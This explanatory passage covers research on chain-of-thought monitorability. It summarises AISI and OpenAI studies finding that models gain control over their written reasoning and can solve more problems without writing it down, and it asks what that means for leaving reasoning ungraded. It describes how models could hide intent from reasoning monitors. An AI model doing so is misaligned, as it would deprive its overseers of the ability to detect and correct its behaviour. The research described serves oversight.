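Leaving reasoning ungraded is worthwhile only if the reasoning is informative. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines an AI system's monitorability as how far people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given a model's written reasoning did better than monitors given only its actions, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

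Researchers have since become more worried, but a March 2026 study by OpenAI was reassuring. It found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, even on request, and a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it. This control declined as models received more training after the initial stage of learning to predict text.

By November the outlook was worse. In another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. They also found that models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. They acknowledge that both measures are imperfect guides to monitorability, but they expect monitoring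 to get harder as models become more intelligent.

The two OpenAI studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because different kinds of later training may have different effects. But the March result is no longer very reassuring. Vincent Cheng also points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew when it was released because the test for this did not yet exist.

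The AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

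Outsiders have difficulty tracking this decline in particular models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about four indicators of how natural and faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps monitors catch problems. None of the companies reported on all four.

All of these causes of decline can occur without anyone grading the reasoning, so a developer who follows the policy perfectly may still end up with reasoning that reveals little. That weakens the case for the policy somewhat, since there will be less to protect. It also weakens the case for step grading, because the more a model can work out without writing, the less its answers depend on the steps it writes, and the easier it becomes for training to improve those steps without improving anything else.
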